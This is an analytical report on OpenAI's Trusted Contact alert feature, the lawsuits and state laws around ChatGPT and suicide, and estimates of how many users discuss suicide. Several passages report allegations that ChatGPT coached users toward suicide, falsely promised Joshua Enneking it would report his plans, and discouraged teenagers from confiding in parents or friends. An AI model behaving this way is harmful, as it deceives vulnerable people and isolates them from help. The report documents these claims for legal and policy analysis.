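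By 1 December 2026, the proceeding under Judge Ethan Schulman reportedly included 33 lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, the same day that eight states sued. Lawyers expect the private suits to join the proceeding. In one of them, the father of Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), the boy had no history of mental health problems, and police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Trusted Contact is not available to 15-year-olds. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works filed two of the other suits over psychosis that they say ChatGPT induced.

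Some cases remain outside the proceeding. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. One set of plaintiffs blames ChatGPT for her death in state court, and his estate is suing in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the estate's suit because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

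The growth from 12 to 33 is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT contributes to a death. In November 2025 the lawyers were already investigating dozens of potential claims, so the total partly reflects how quickly they could prepare them. ChatGPT also had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and some of that many people will die by suicide after using it whether or not it contributed.

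### Product or service?

Much of the coordinated proceeding depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took reasonable care. If ChatGPT is a service, the families generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

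Courts have disagreed about whether chatbots and social media platforms count as products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated a Character.AI chatbot as a product because the mother suing had objected to specific design features. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook is more like a service. That same year, a federal court in California considered whether each disputed function resembled a product. That approach might suit a complaint about missing alerts, because the lack of any way to notify a relative is a specific gap that OpenAI has since partly filled.

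Whether ChatGPT is legally a product may also affect whether a jury hears about Trusted Contact. California's rules of evidence generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction doesn't apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the families have a better chance of using Trusted Contact to argue that a safer design was possible.

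OpenAI may have other defences. A National Law Review article predicts that AI companies will invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many claims over content that other people post. That argument is harder to make for a chatbot, which writes its own replies. Character.AI also argued that users have a free-speech right to receive what its chatbot produces, but the Florida judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. In California, OpenAI cannot argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously, because the civil code bars that defence.

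Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn. This would be harder to argue if the user had enrolled in Trusted Contact and a reviewer had read and dismissed the conversation. By offering alerts, OpenAI may have exposed itself to a new kind of claim, from the family of an enrolled user whose contact was never alerted.

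Judge Schulman had apparently neither decided the product question nor set a trial date by early December 2026.

### Did the lawsuits produce Trusted Contact?

| Date | In court | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | First mention of an opt-in alert to a chosen contact |
| September 2025 | | Parental alerts begin |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits | |
| By 26 January 2026 | Gray's suit, which asks for mandatory reporting to emergency contacts, is on file | |
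| 3 February 2026 | Judge Murphy coordinates 12 cases | |
| 27 February 2026 | | Promise of Trusted Contact |
| 7 May 2026 | | Launch |
| 11 June 2026 | Carrier sues | |

OpenAI first mentioned the idea in a post on the day the Raines sued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) covered the suit and the post together, and Tech Policy Press placed the post after the first news reports about the case. The Los Angeles Times (2025) noted that OpenAI's plans included making it easier for people to reach close contacts. In the post, OpenAI referred to "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises.

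Adam Raine's death and the publicity around it therefore very likely prompted the post, or at least its timing. It is less clear whether they prompted the idea. OpenAI probably took longer than an afternoon to draw up its list of planned safeguards, but it may have known for some time that a lawsuit or news story was coming.

Gray's request for alerts can't be the source of the idea, because OpenAI had published the idea five months before the court had notice of her suit. Her request could still have affected whether and how soon OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI promised Trusted Contact in the same post where it discussed the lawsuits and told readers that lawyers planned to file more. It introduced the lawsuits with the word "Separately", and said it was working on the feature with its expert council and its network of physicians. This wording is weak evidence that the feature and the lawsuits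 were separate, because a company being sued has an obvious reason to keep the two subjects apart.

The order of events is also weak evidence that the lawsuits led OpenAI to build Trusted Contact. Families were suing so often that almost any launch date after August 2025 would have come within a few months of a new case. OpenAI also had other reasons to build it, since it was already sending alerts to parents and a version for adults was a natural next step. But the parental alerts came a month after the Raines sued, so the lawsuit may have influenced Trusted Contact by prompting those alerts.

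The design doesn't show whether Gray's suit influenced OpenAI either. OpenAI made alerts voluntary and subject to review, which is very different from what Gray asked for. Her suit may have had little influence, or OpenAI may have made the smallest change that would still look like a response to it.

The lawsuits and the deaths behind them probably made OpenAI build Trusted Contact sooner than it otherwise would have. The public evidence does not show that OpenAI would never have built the feature without them. OpenAI's internal records would show when work on it began and what reasons staff gave at the time, and the families' lawyers may be able to obtain those records through the coordinated proceeding.

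## Government action: state lawsuits and chatbot laws

Governments as well as families pressed OpenAI before it launched Trusted Contact. State attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) had written to the company, a federal regulator had opened an inquiry, and California and New York had passed laws on how some chatbots must respond to suicidal users. Most of these officials were worried about children, but Trusted Contact is for adults.

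### Before the launch

In September 2025, soon after the Raines sued, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI. The company is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, which made their letter hard to ignore. According to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, they called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and pointed out that the company's founding documents list the safe use of AI as a goal.

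The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry that month into how chatbots affect children. In October, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In December, a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for stronger safeguards. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) describes their concern for vulnerable users in general, which would include adults.

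Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The investigation concerned a mass shooting at Florida State University, so it probably had little to do with Trusted Contact, a feature for people at risk of suicide.

Official pressure probably did not give OpenAI the idea for Trusted Contact. The company had already suggested it in August 2025, before the September letter and the federal inquiry. New York had passed its law by then, but that law requires referral to a crisis service, which ChatGPT already offered. The pressure may have affected the timing, since a company under investigation has reason to show progress. Even so, the parental alerts match what officials wanted much more closely than Trusted Contact does.

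### What California and New York require

California enacted its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. The law bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal ideation or self-harm. This applies to users of all ages, whether they express a passing thought or a detailed plan. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website.

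Companies must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals in the past year (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). They can't include personal information about users.

An earlier draft of California's law, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular independent audits. The number of referrals is a poor substitute for these measures, because a company whose system misses half the people at risk will report fewer referrals than one whose system catches them all, and may therefore look safer. The reports also don't have to cover alerts to friends or relatives, so they may give no indication of how many people use Trusted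 Contact.

It is unclear whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT. The law defines a companion chatbot largely by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT can remember personal details and many people confide in it, so it seems to fit. *California companion chatbot bill*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, warns that the law may reach chatbots not designed purely for social use. But a later analysis for the California Legislature contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions. OpenAI already refers users to crisis lines, so whether the law covers ChatGPT matters mainly for the annual reports and for private lawsuits, which SB 243 allows.

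New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service such as 988, but it doesn't require public reports. OpenAI has a better chance of falling outside this law, which exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI's recent advertisements, for example, show ChatGPT helping to run a farm and a family tamale business. But the exemption would be harder to defend if a court looked at how people use ChatGPT rather than how OpenAI markets it.

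Neither law requires a company to tell anyone other than the user. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that California's legislation would require chatbots to notify parents or authorities in some cases, but SB 243 as enacted does not require this.

The CHAT Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would require companies to tell a parent immediately if a minor's conversation with a companion chatbot involved suicidal ideation. No comparable requirement for adults is known, but other states passed or debated chatbot laws in 2026, and one of those laws may include it.

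### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, 25 days after Trusted Contact launched, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company and Sam Altman of unfair and deceptive business practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance.

The deception claims give Florida an advantage over the families because the state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It has to show that OpenAI said or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that person's detriment. Florida points to OpenAI's statements that safety is core to its mission and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could give dangerous answers, failed to warn people, and cut the safety testing of GPT-4o from months to a week.

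Florida's claims about suicide rely heavily on the private lawsuits, including those over Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin. The allegation most relevant to alerts is that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he shared specific and imminent plans, but then did not report them. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made the same criticism in public, according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). If the allegation is true, Enneking may have expected ChatGPT to send someone to him.

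Florida also faults the parental alerts, because families have to link their accounts first and OpenAI notifies parents only in "limited situations". But the complaint doesn't mention Trusted Contact, even though it cites a document dated 25 May, after the feature launched. Florida's lawyers may have left it out because their case focuses on children, or because a new safeguard would help OpenAI. They don't ask for alerts either. Florida wants OpenAI to stop misleading consumers, warn them of the risks and get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. It also wants damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

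In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI defended itself by listing its protections for minors: a tool that predicts users' ages, a more protective version of ChatGPT for anyone whose age is in doubt, and parental controls. The list did not include Trusted Contact. When a group of states subpoenaed the company, it said that its safeguards direct minors and people in difficulty to "trusted human contacts", according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. That could mean Trusted Contact, or just ChatGPT's suggestions that people talk to someone they know.

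On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a much broader temporary order, described in Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The order would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party, but neither measure would help a suicidal adult reach a friend.

British Columbia also sued OpenAI that month, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The suit may well concern the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in the province. Florida alleges that the killer had talked extensively with ChatGPT.

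### The eight suits of October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, so the suits do not represent eight independent investigations reaching the same conclusion.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT has coached people to kill themselves, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa's petition cites private lawsuits by parents (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026), so at least some of its evidence on suicide comes from other plaintiffs' allegations. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat several of OpenAI's safety measures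 as a façade and complain that users can easily get around some of the guardrails.

Arizona makes the allegation most relevant to Trusted Contact, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing the same information with parents, authorities or friends. If ChatGPT does that to adults too, it could undermine the feature before any alert goes out, by persuading them to distance themselves from their contact or not to name one.

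It is unclear whether any of the eight complaints mentions Trusted Contact. OpenAI's public reply did not mention it. The company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, probably because the states emphasized children. It also conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted industry-wide policies. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August, although the states doubt that the newer version is any less dangerous.

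The suits could still affect the feature. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT and strengthen protections for users. A judge could order alerts as one of those changes, or a settlement could require them. OpenAI could also cite Trusted Contact as evidence that it takes suicide seriously. The states would then have reason to ask how many people have enrolled and how often the alerts work, and to check what OpenAI has told the public about the feature. OpenAI's warnings that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that alerts may be mistaken would help it defend those statements.

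### Should the law require alerts?

Trusted Contact works only if both the user and the contact agree to it. A legal duty to alert someone could apply to users who never agreed to alerts and haven't named a contact. OpenAI would have to decide whom to tell. For most adults, the only obvious choice would be the police or an ambulance service, which would need to know where the person was. According to Florida's complaint, people can use ChatGPT without an account, so OpenAI may not even have a name. To make the duty work for everyone, the company would have to collect identifying details from every user or turn away anyone who refused.

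There is a serious case for such a duty, because people who don't enrol may be in as much danger as those who do, and OpenAI's systems may still detect it. If Florida's account of Enneking is right, he described a specific plan to a company that could have called for help. It would be hard to explain to his family that nobody called because he hadn't enrolled. Altman has accepted part of this argument. ConsumerAffairs quotes him as saying it "may be very reasonable" for OpenAI to call the authorities when a young person is seriously discussing suicide and the company can't reach the parents. But he left open which authorities it would call, how serious the danger would have to be and how it would protect privacy.

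The law on therapists is a useful comparison because they know their patients far better than OpenAI knows its users. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone else may have a duty to protect that person. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenspan*, a California appeals court declined to extend this duty to warning parents that their daughter might kill herself, because it gave confidentiality more weight when only the patient was in danger. The psychiatrist still had to take reasonable care of her. It would be odd to require a chatbot company to warn a user's relatives when a psychiatrist may keep the same information private.

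A duty to alert would also need a much stricter threshold than the referral laws use. SB 243 can cover any expression of suicidal ideation because showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. A mistaken call to the police could be frightening or dangerous, and a mistaken message to a relative can't be taken back. If the law punished companies for missed cases but not for false alarms, they would have reason to send alerts whenever in doubt.

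Even a correct alert can go to the wrong person. A user may be suicidal because of a violent partner, who might also be the easiest person for OpenAI to find. Trusted Contact reduces some of this danger by letting the user choose who is alerted. To avoid an alert, users might also hide suicidal thoughts, as they might under the mandatory reporting that Stephanie Gray wants, or switch to a chatbot that doesn't send alerts.

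The objection about consent is weaker for children, because parents already make many decisions for them and are usually the right people to tell. But a law like the CHAT Act would need an exception for children who are in danger from a parent, and a company would rarely be able to identify those children.

For adults, the objections outweigh the case for a general duty to alert, at least until there is good evidence that alerts are accurate and helpful. A duty to offer alerts would be easier to defend. The law could require large chatbot companies to let adults name a contact, invite them to do so when they open an account, and publish how many people enrol, how many alerts go out and how long reviews take. Companies would send alerts only about people who had agreed to them, so anyone who didn't name a contact would be no better protected than they are now.

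## Usage data: how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's users show signs of planning or intending suicide. Journalists multiplied that share by ChatGPT's number of users and reported that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with it. That figure is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many people might need Trusted Contact, but OpenAI called the rate an initial estimate, and ChatGPT's reported number of users has since grown by half.

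### Users and messages

OpenAI reported on 27 October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

One percentage is a share of users and the other is a share of messages. A user who describes a plan in 40 messages one evening adds one to the count of users and up to 40 to the count of messages. Someone who only hints at wanting to die may add to the message count but not to the user count, which requires explicit signs of planning or intent. The message percentage also falls when people send more messages about other subjects, because those messages increase the total.

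Some news reports confused the share of users with the share of messages. Torre News' *Over a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* applied both percentages to 800 million users and concluded that 1.2 million people had discussed suicide and about 400,000 had shown signs of intent. The 400,000 figure is meaningless because 0.05% is a share of messages. The report also made the 1.2 million sound like the milder group, but those users showed explicit signs of planning or intent. The number of users who mention suicidal thoughts of any kind is probably higher, but OpenAI's post doesn't include that number.

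The message percentage can still give a rough estimate of how many such messages these users send. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 700 million weekly users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If OpenAI's October rates also held then, about 1.05 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and nearly 9 million messages a week contained signs of suicidal ideation or intent. If those users had written all of those messages, they would have averaged about eight each a week. The true average was probably lower, since people with suicidal thoughts but no plan wrote some of them.

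Adam Raine, who had 377 flagged messages, was therefore far from typical. For many users, the flagging system may have only a few relevant sentences to assess.

### From 0.15% to more than a million people

Shortly before OpenAI published its estimate, Sam Altman said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. It had more than 1 billion active users by the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

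| Date | Weekly users | 0.15% of that total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.35 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million |

Only the top row combines a rate and a total from the same period. The other two rows assume that the rate has stayed the same, and therefore that the 400 million newer users discuss suicide as often as the earlier ones did. If the newer users did so half as often, the September figure would be 1.5 million, and if they did so twice as often, it would be 2.4 million. Existing users' behavior may have changed too. Some may be more careful about what they type after reading about the lawsuits, and others may confide in ChatGPT more after using it for two years.

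"More than a million" is a safer claim than 1.8 million. With 1.2 billion users, the weekly number would drop below a million only if the rate fell below about 0.08%, little more than half the original estimate. In September 2026, NPR still based its estimate of more than a million on the October 2025 data.

The rate itself could be wrong. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result significantly, and that later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones. If OpenAI published a rate of 0.10% next year, readers couldn't tell whether fewer users were planning suicide or the company had changed its definition.

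OpenAI's definition of a user is also somewhat uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. A person who has two accounts, or who uses ChatGPT on two devices without logging in, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

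Double counting affects the estimate of people at risk less than the total audience, because someone with two accounts appears twice among the 1.8 million only if they discuss suicide on both in the same week. It would be a more serious problem if OpenAI calculated the 0.15% from logged-in users alone. People who don't log in may be more willing to write about suicide, or may use ChatGPT only for quick questions.

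### Rates for other chatbots

Published figures for other chatbots tend to cover much broader subjects than suicide. Anthropic analysed a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% involved personal guidance, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. That category covers any request for both information and a view on what to do next, so the figure can't be used as the share of conversations about suicide.

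Such figures can vary widely with the definition used. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection for their paper *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. They found that an identifiable real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem in 0.21% of the conversations, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way. They didn't report a rate for suicide.

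OpenAI's definition is narrow too, and its post didn't explain how it distinguishes explicit signs from implicit ones. A broader definition could produce a much larger number from the same conversations. McBain and colleagues' 0.21% isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%, because they counted conversations and OpenAI counted users, who may have dozens of conversations in a week.

OpenAI's rate is also a poor guide to chatbots built for mental health. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of one such chatbot, found that the chatbot's users screened positive for suicide risk more often than patients in ordinary outpatient care. Most of the users who screened positive said they were already receiving psychiatric care.

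### Danger, repetition and the effect of ChatGPT

OpenAI's estimate doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million users were in immediate danger. An explicit sign of *potential* planning could come from someone with a date in mind, or from someone describing a plan they gave up last month. OpenAI's software will also have misread some users and missed others, and some people in great danger never type anything about it.

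The weekly figure also doesn't show how many of the same people appear week after week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if different people did. Some evidence suggests a lot of overlap. In *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a British survey of patients who had thought about suicide in the past year, 75% had had such thoughts at least once a week and 32% daily or almost daily. These percentages cover thoughts rather than plans, so the overlap among OpenAI's users could be smaller.

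Whether the same people write about suicide repeatedly matters a lot for Trusted Contact. A million people who each have one terrible week would need one alert each, but a smaller group who write about suicide every week would trigger repeated alerts to the same friends, who might stop responding, as Alice Carrier's friends might have done.

The figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk of suicide, because OpenAI would have counted a user who felt calmer after the conversation the same as one who felt worse. Evidence of harm from patients and surveys is suggestive at best. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients in Nigeria, found three whose suicidal thoughts got worse after chatbot exchanges that left them feeling rejected or dismissed. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, participants with suicidal thoughts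 in the past year reported more harmful chatbot behaviour, more reliance on chatbots and more destabilising experiences than other participants. But people who are already struggling may use chatbots more, and may be more easily hurt by a bad answer. A better study would follow similar people over time and compare those who confided in ChatGPT with those who didn't.

### How the rate compares with the general population

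*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* quotes official survey figures in which 5.2% of American adults, or about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide. SAMHSA's 2025 survey put the number at 13.9 million. The 5.2% figure covers a year and counts serious thoughts, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week and requires explicit signs of planning or intent. So although the first is about 35 times the second, the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are less suicidal than other people.

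A closer match is the 4.9 million American adults, roughly 1.8%, who told SAMHSA that they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If ChatGPT's users made plans at that rate, and everyone who made one discussed it with ChatGPT in about four different weeks of the year, the weekly rate would be about 0.15% (1.8% × 4.3 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.15%).

Four weeks is plausible, but so are one and ten. Many people with a plan would never mention it to a chatbot, which would make 0.15% look high. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world and include teenagers. OpenAI's rate therefore doesn't show whether its users are more suicidal than the general population, less suicidal, or about the same.

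### Surveys of people who turn to chatbots

Surveys can reach people whom OpenAI's estimate leaves out, including those who have suicidal thoughts but would rather not tell a chatbot. In an August 2026 preprint, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts. Participants said they were less likely to use a chatbot than to turn to people they knew or to professionals. Their intention to use a chatbot was correlated with their intention to use anonymous online sources, but not with their intention to seek help from either group.

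After adjusting for how readily people sought help in general, Heo and colleagues also found that participants more inclined to use a chatbot were more inclined to turn to a partner but less inclined to turn to friends. If this pattern is real, some of the people Trusted Contact is meant for would be more comfortable naming a partner than a friend. But with 58 participants and many comparisons, it could easily be chance, and intentions are a poor guide to what people do in a crisis.

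A much larger survey also found a preference for human help. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. About 35% used AI for mental health support at least one day in a typical week. The researchers asked roughly half the sample to imagine having suicidal thoughts, and this group rated professional help two points higher than AI on a seven-point scale.

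Participants who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for support (adjusted odds ratio 1.03), but were more likely to use it heavily (2.42, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95). Heavy use included using it every day, or for at least an hour a day on three or four days a week. The size of the association is uncertain because only 99 participants were heavy users and the sample came from a commercial online panel. Ueda and colleagues didn't ask whether participants had told the AI about their suicidal thoughts.

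Their results are mildly encouraging about whether users have someone to name. About 85% of participants had at least one friend they could confide in, and those without one were not clearly more likely to use AI for support. Varadarajan and colleagues' survey was less encouraging, with about 40% having turned to AI partly because they had no one they trusted.

A contact who receives an alert may not have known that the user confides in ChatGPT. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody that they had done so. But in the British survey, 88% of patients who had used the internet in connection with suicide had told someone about their suicidal thoughts, compared with 73% of other patients. Patients usually confided in mental health professionals, so a relative or friend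 might still not know.

### What "good adoption" could mean

OpenAI has described adoption of Trusted Contact as good without giving a number. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had enrolled, that would be 12 million people, which a company could fairly call good adoption for an optional setting. But if people at risk enrolled at the same rate, the feature could help at most 18,000 of the 1.8 million users in the September estimate.

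The table shows how many of those 1.8 million would be enrolled at different adoption levels, depending on whether people at risk are less or more likely than others to sign up. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Share of all users enrolled | At-risk users enrol half as often | Equally often | Twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
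| 20% | 180,000 | 360,000 | 720,000 |

Even these numbers are too generous, because the 1.2 billion weekly users include teenagers and people without accounts, who can't enrol.

It isn't clear which column is closest to the truth. People with worse symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help, a pattern Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) call help negation in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. That would lower enrolment among the people who most need the feature. But people who have survived a crisis have a reason to prepare for another, and ChatGPT may suggest the feature to users who write about suicidal thoughts.

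Many users may not have heard of Trusted Contact. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other existing users had never received a notice about it. When a colleague asked ChatGPT about it by voice, the first answer was that she might be thinking of another app.

Total enrolment would also not show when people signed up. A user who enrols during a crisis, at ChatGPT's suggestion, is counted immediately but has no protection until the contact accepts, which could take up to a week. It would be more useful to know what share of the adults whose messages show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent already had a contact in place when they wrote them. OpenAI could probably calculate this, since it has already estimated how many such users there are.

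High enrolment would create a heavy workload for OpenAI's reviewers. If 5% of the 1.8 million were enrolled and the system flagged all of them, reviewers would have to read 90,000 users' conversations every week, or more than 500 an hour around the clock.

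## Company disclosures: automated detection and human review

OpenAI says the team that would handle that workload is small. The company has described each step between a user's message and an alert, but with few numbers, and most of the numbers it has published do not measure alerts.

### Monitoring, flag and warning

The process starts with software that monitors what enrolled users type. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April post mainly about violence, lists the company's general tools for finding harmful activity. These include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Hash-matching can't assess newly written messages, so Trusted Contact probably relies mainly on classifiers and reasoning models. A fast classifier might screen every message and pass worrying ones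 to a slower reasoning model, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it works that way.

OpenAI describes the test for flagging a conversation in almost the same words as the test for sending an alert. The system looks for signs that a user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates "a serious safety concern", and reviewers then decide whether the conversation may indicate "a serious safety situation". Readers can't tell from this wording how much stricter the reviewers are than the software. Someone who writes that she has had suicidal thoughts for years and doesn't expect to act on them might meet both tests, only the first, or neither.

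OpenAI warns the user after a conversation is flagged and before a person reviews it. The company promises that no conversation goes to human review without this warning. That promise presumably covers only reviews for Trusted Contact, because OpenAI's staff also read conversations flagged for possible violence, and the April post doesn't mention warning those users first.

A user who receives the warning can't be sure that anyone will read the conversation. In its launch post, OpenAI described human review as the next step, but on its help page it says only that reviewers "may" look at a flagged conversation. The help page could be worded more cautiously, or OpenAI could be dropping some flags before a person sees them, perhaps when a second automated check finds nothing serious.

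Outsiders could also use the warning to study the system. Researchers could ask several hundred enrolled users to record every warning, whether their contact then received an alert, and whether they had been in danger at the time. If the volunteers also recorded dangerous periods that brought no warning, researchers could roughly estimate both precision and recall without OpenAI's help. The study would need careful clinical supervision, and volunteers might write to ChatGPT differently because they knew they were in a study.

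### A small team with a one-hour target

OpenAI describes the people who make the final decision as specially trained, but it hasn't said whether they are clinicians, what the training covers, how long it lasts, or whether they are employees or contractors. It also hasn't published their working hours. The team probably works around the clock, since a one-hour target makes little sense unless someone is on duty at night.

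The April post gives more detail about the reviewers who handle possible violence. They learn OpenAI's policies and protocols, have limited access to user data and work under confidentiality rules. They look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss a case, act on it or escalate it for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

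Trusted Contact may use a similar process, but OpenAI hasn't said so. Reviewers' access to a user's earlier messages and to a psychologist would matter a great deal. A reviewer who sees only one conversation might not be able to tell a dark joke from a real threat, even when the previous month's messages would have settled the question. A reviewer with no clinical training would make much safer decisions with a psychologist's advice.

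According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, "a small team of specially trained reviewers" also reviews alerts to parents. This may be the same team that reviews Trusted Contact alerts, but the test is different. For teenagers, the software looks for signs of serious self-harm concerns and the reviewers look for "signs of acute distress". A reader can sometimes recognise distress from the writing itself, but judging a safety concern also requires guessing what the person may do next. Someone who has calmly decided to die may show little distress.

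OpenAI also hasn't said how the team reviews messages in different languages. Trusted Contact is offered in most countries, so the team has to judge messages in dozens of languages, including slang and indirect ways of talking about death. OpenAI could hire reviewers for the main languages and use machine translation for the rest, but translation would slow the review and might lose nuance.

A "small" team can probably read only a limited number of conversations. For example, 50 people who each reviewed for 40 hours a week and spent ten minutes on each conversation could read 12,000 a week. At that rate, reading the 90,000 a week in the earlier calculation would take 375 people. So either OpenAI's team is larger than "small" suggests, or reviewers work faster than this, or they receive far fewer flags.

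OpenAI doesn't say whether its one-hour target for reviews counts from the worrying message or from the flag, or how often it meets the target. An average of 40 minutes, for example, could include many five-minute reviews and some that take four hours, and the slow ones matter most for a person in danger.

### When OpenAI contacts the police

Under its published rule, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, method or time. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to them, and it doesn't appear to have announced a change for adults since then.

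A user who plans to kill a relative and then himself is a danger to others as well as himself, so the rule on violence would apply, and OpenAI could call the police whether or not he had enrolled in Trusted Contact.

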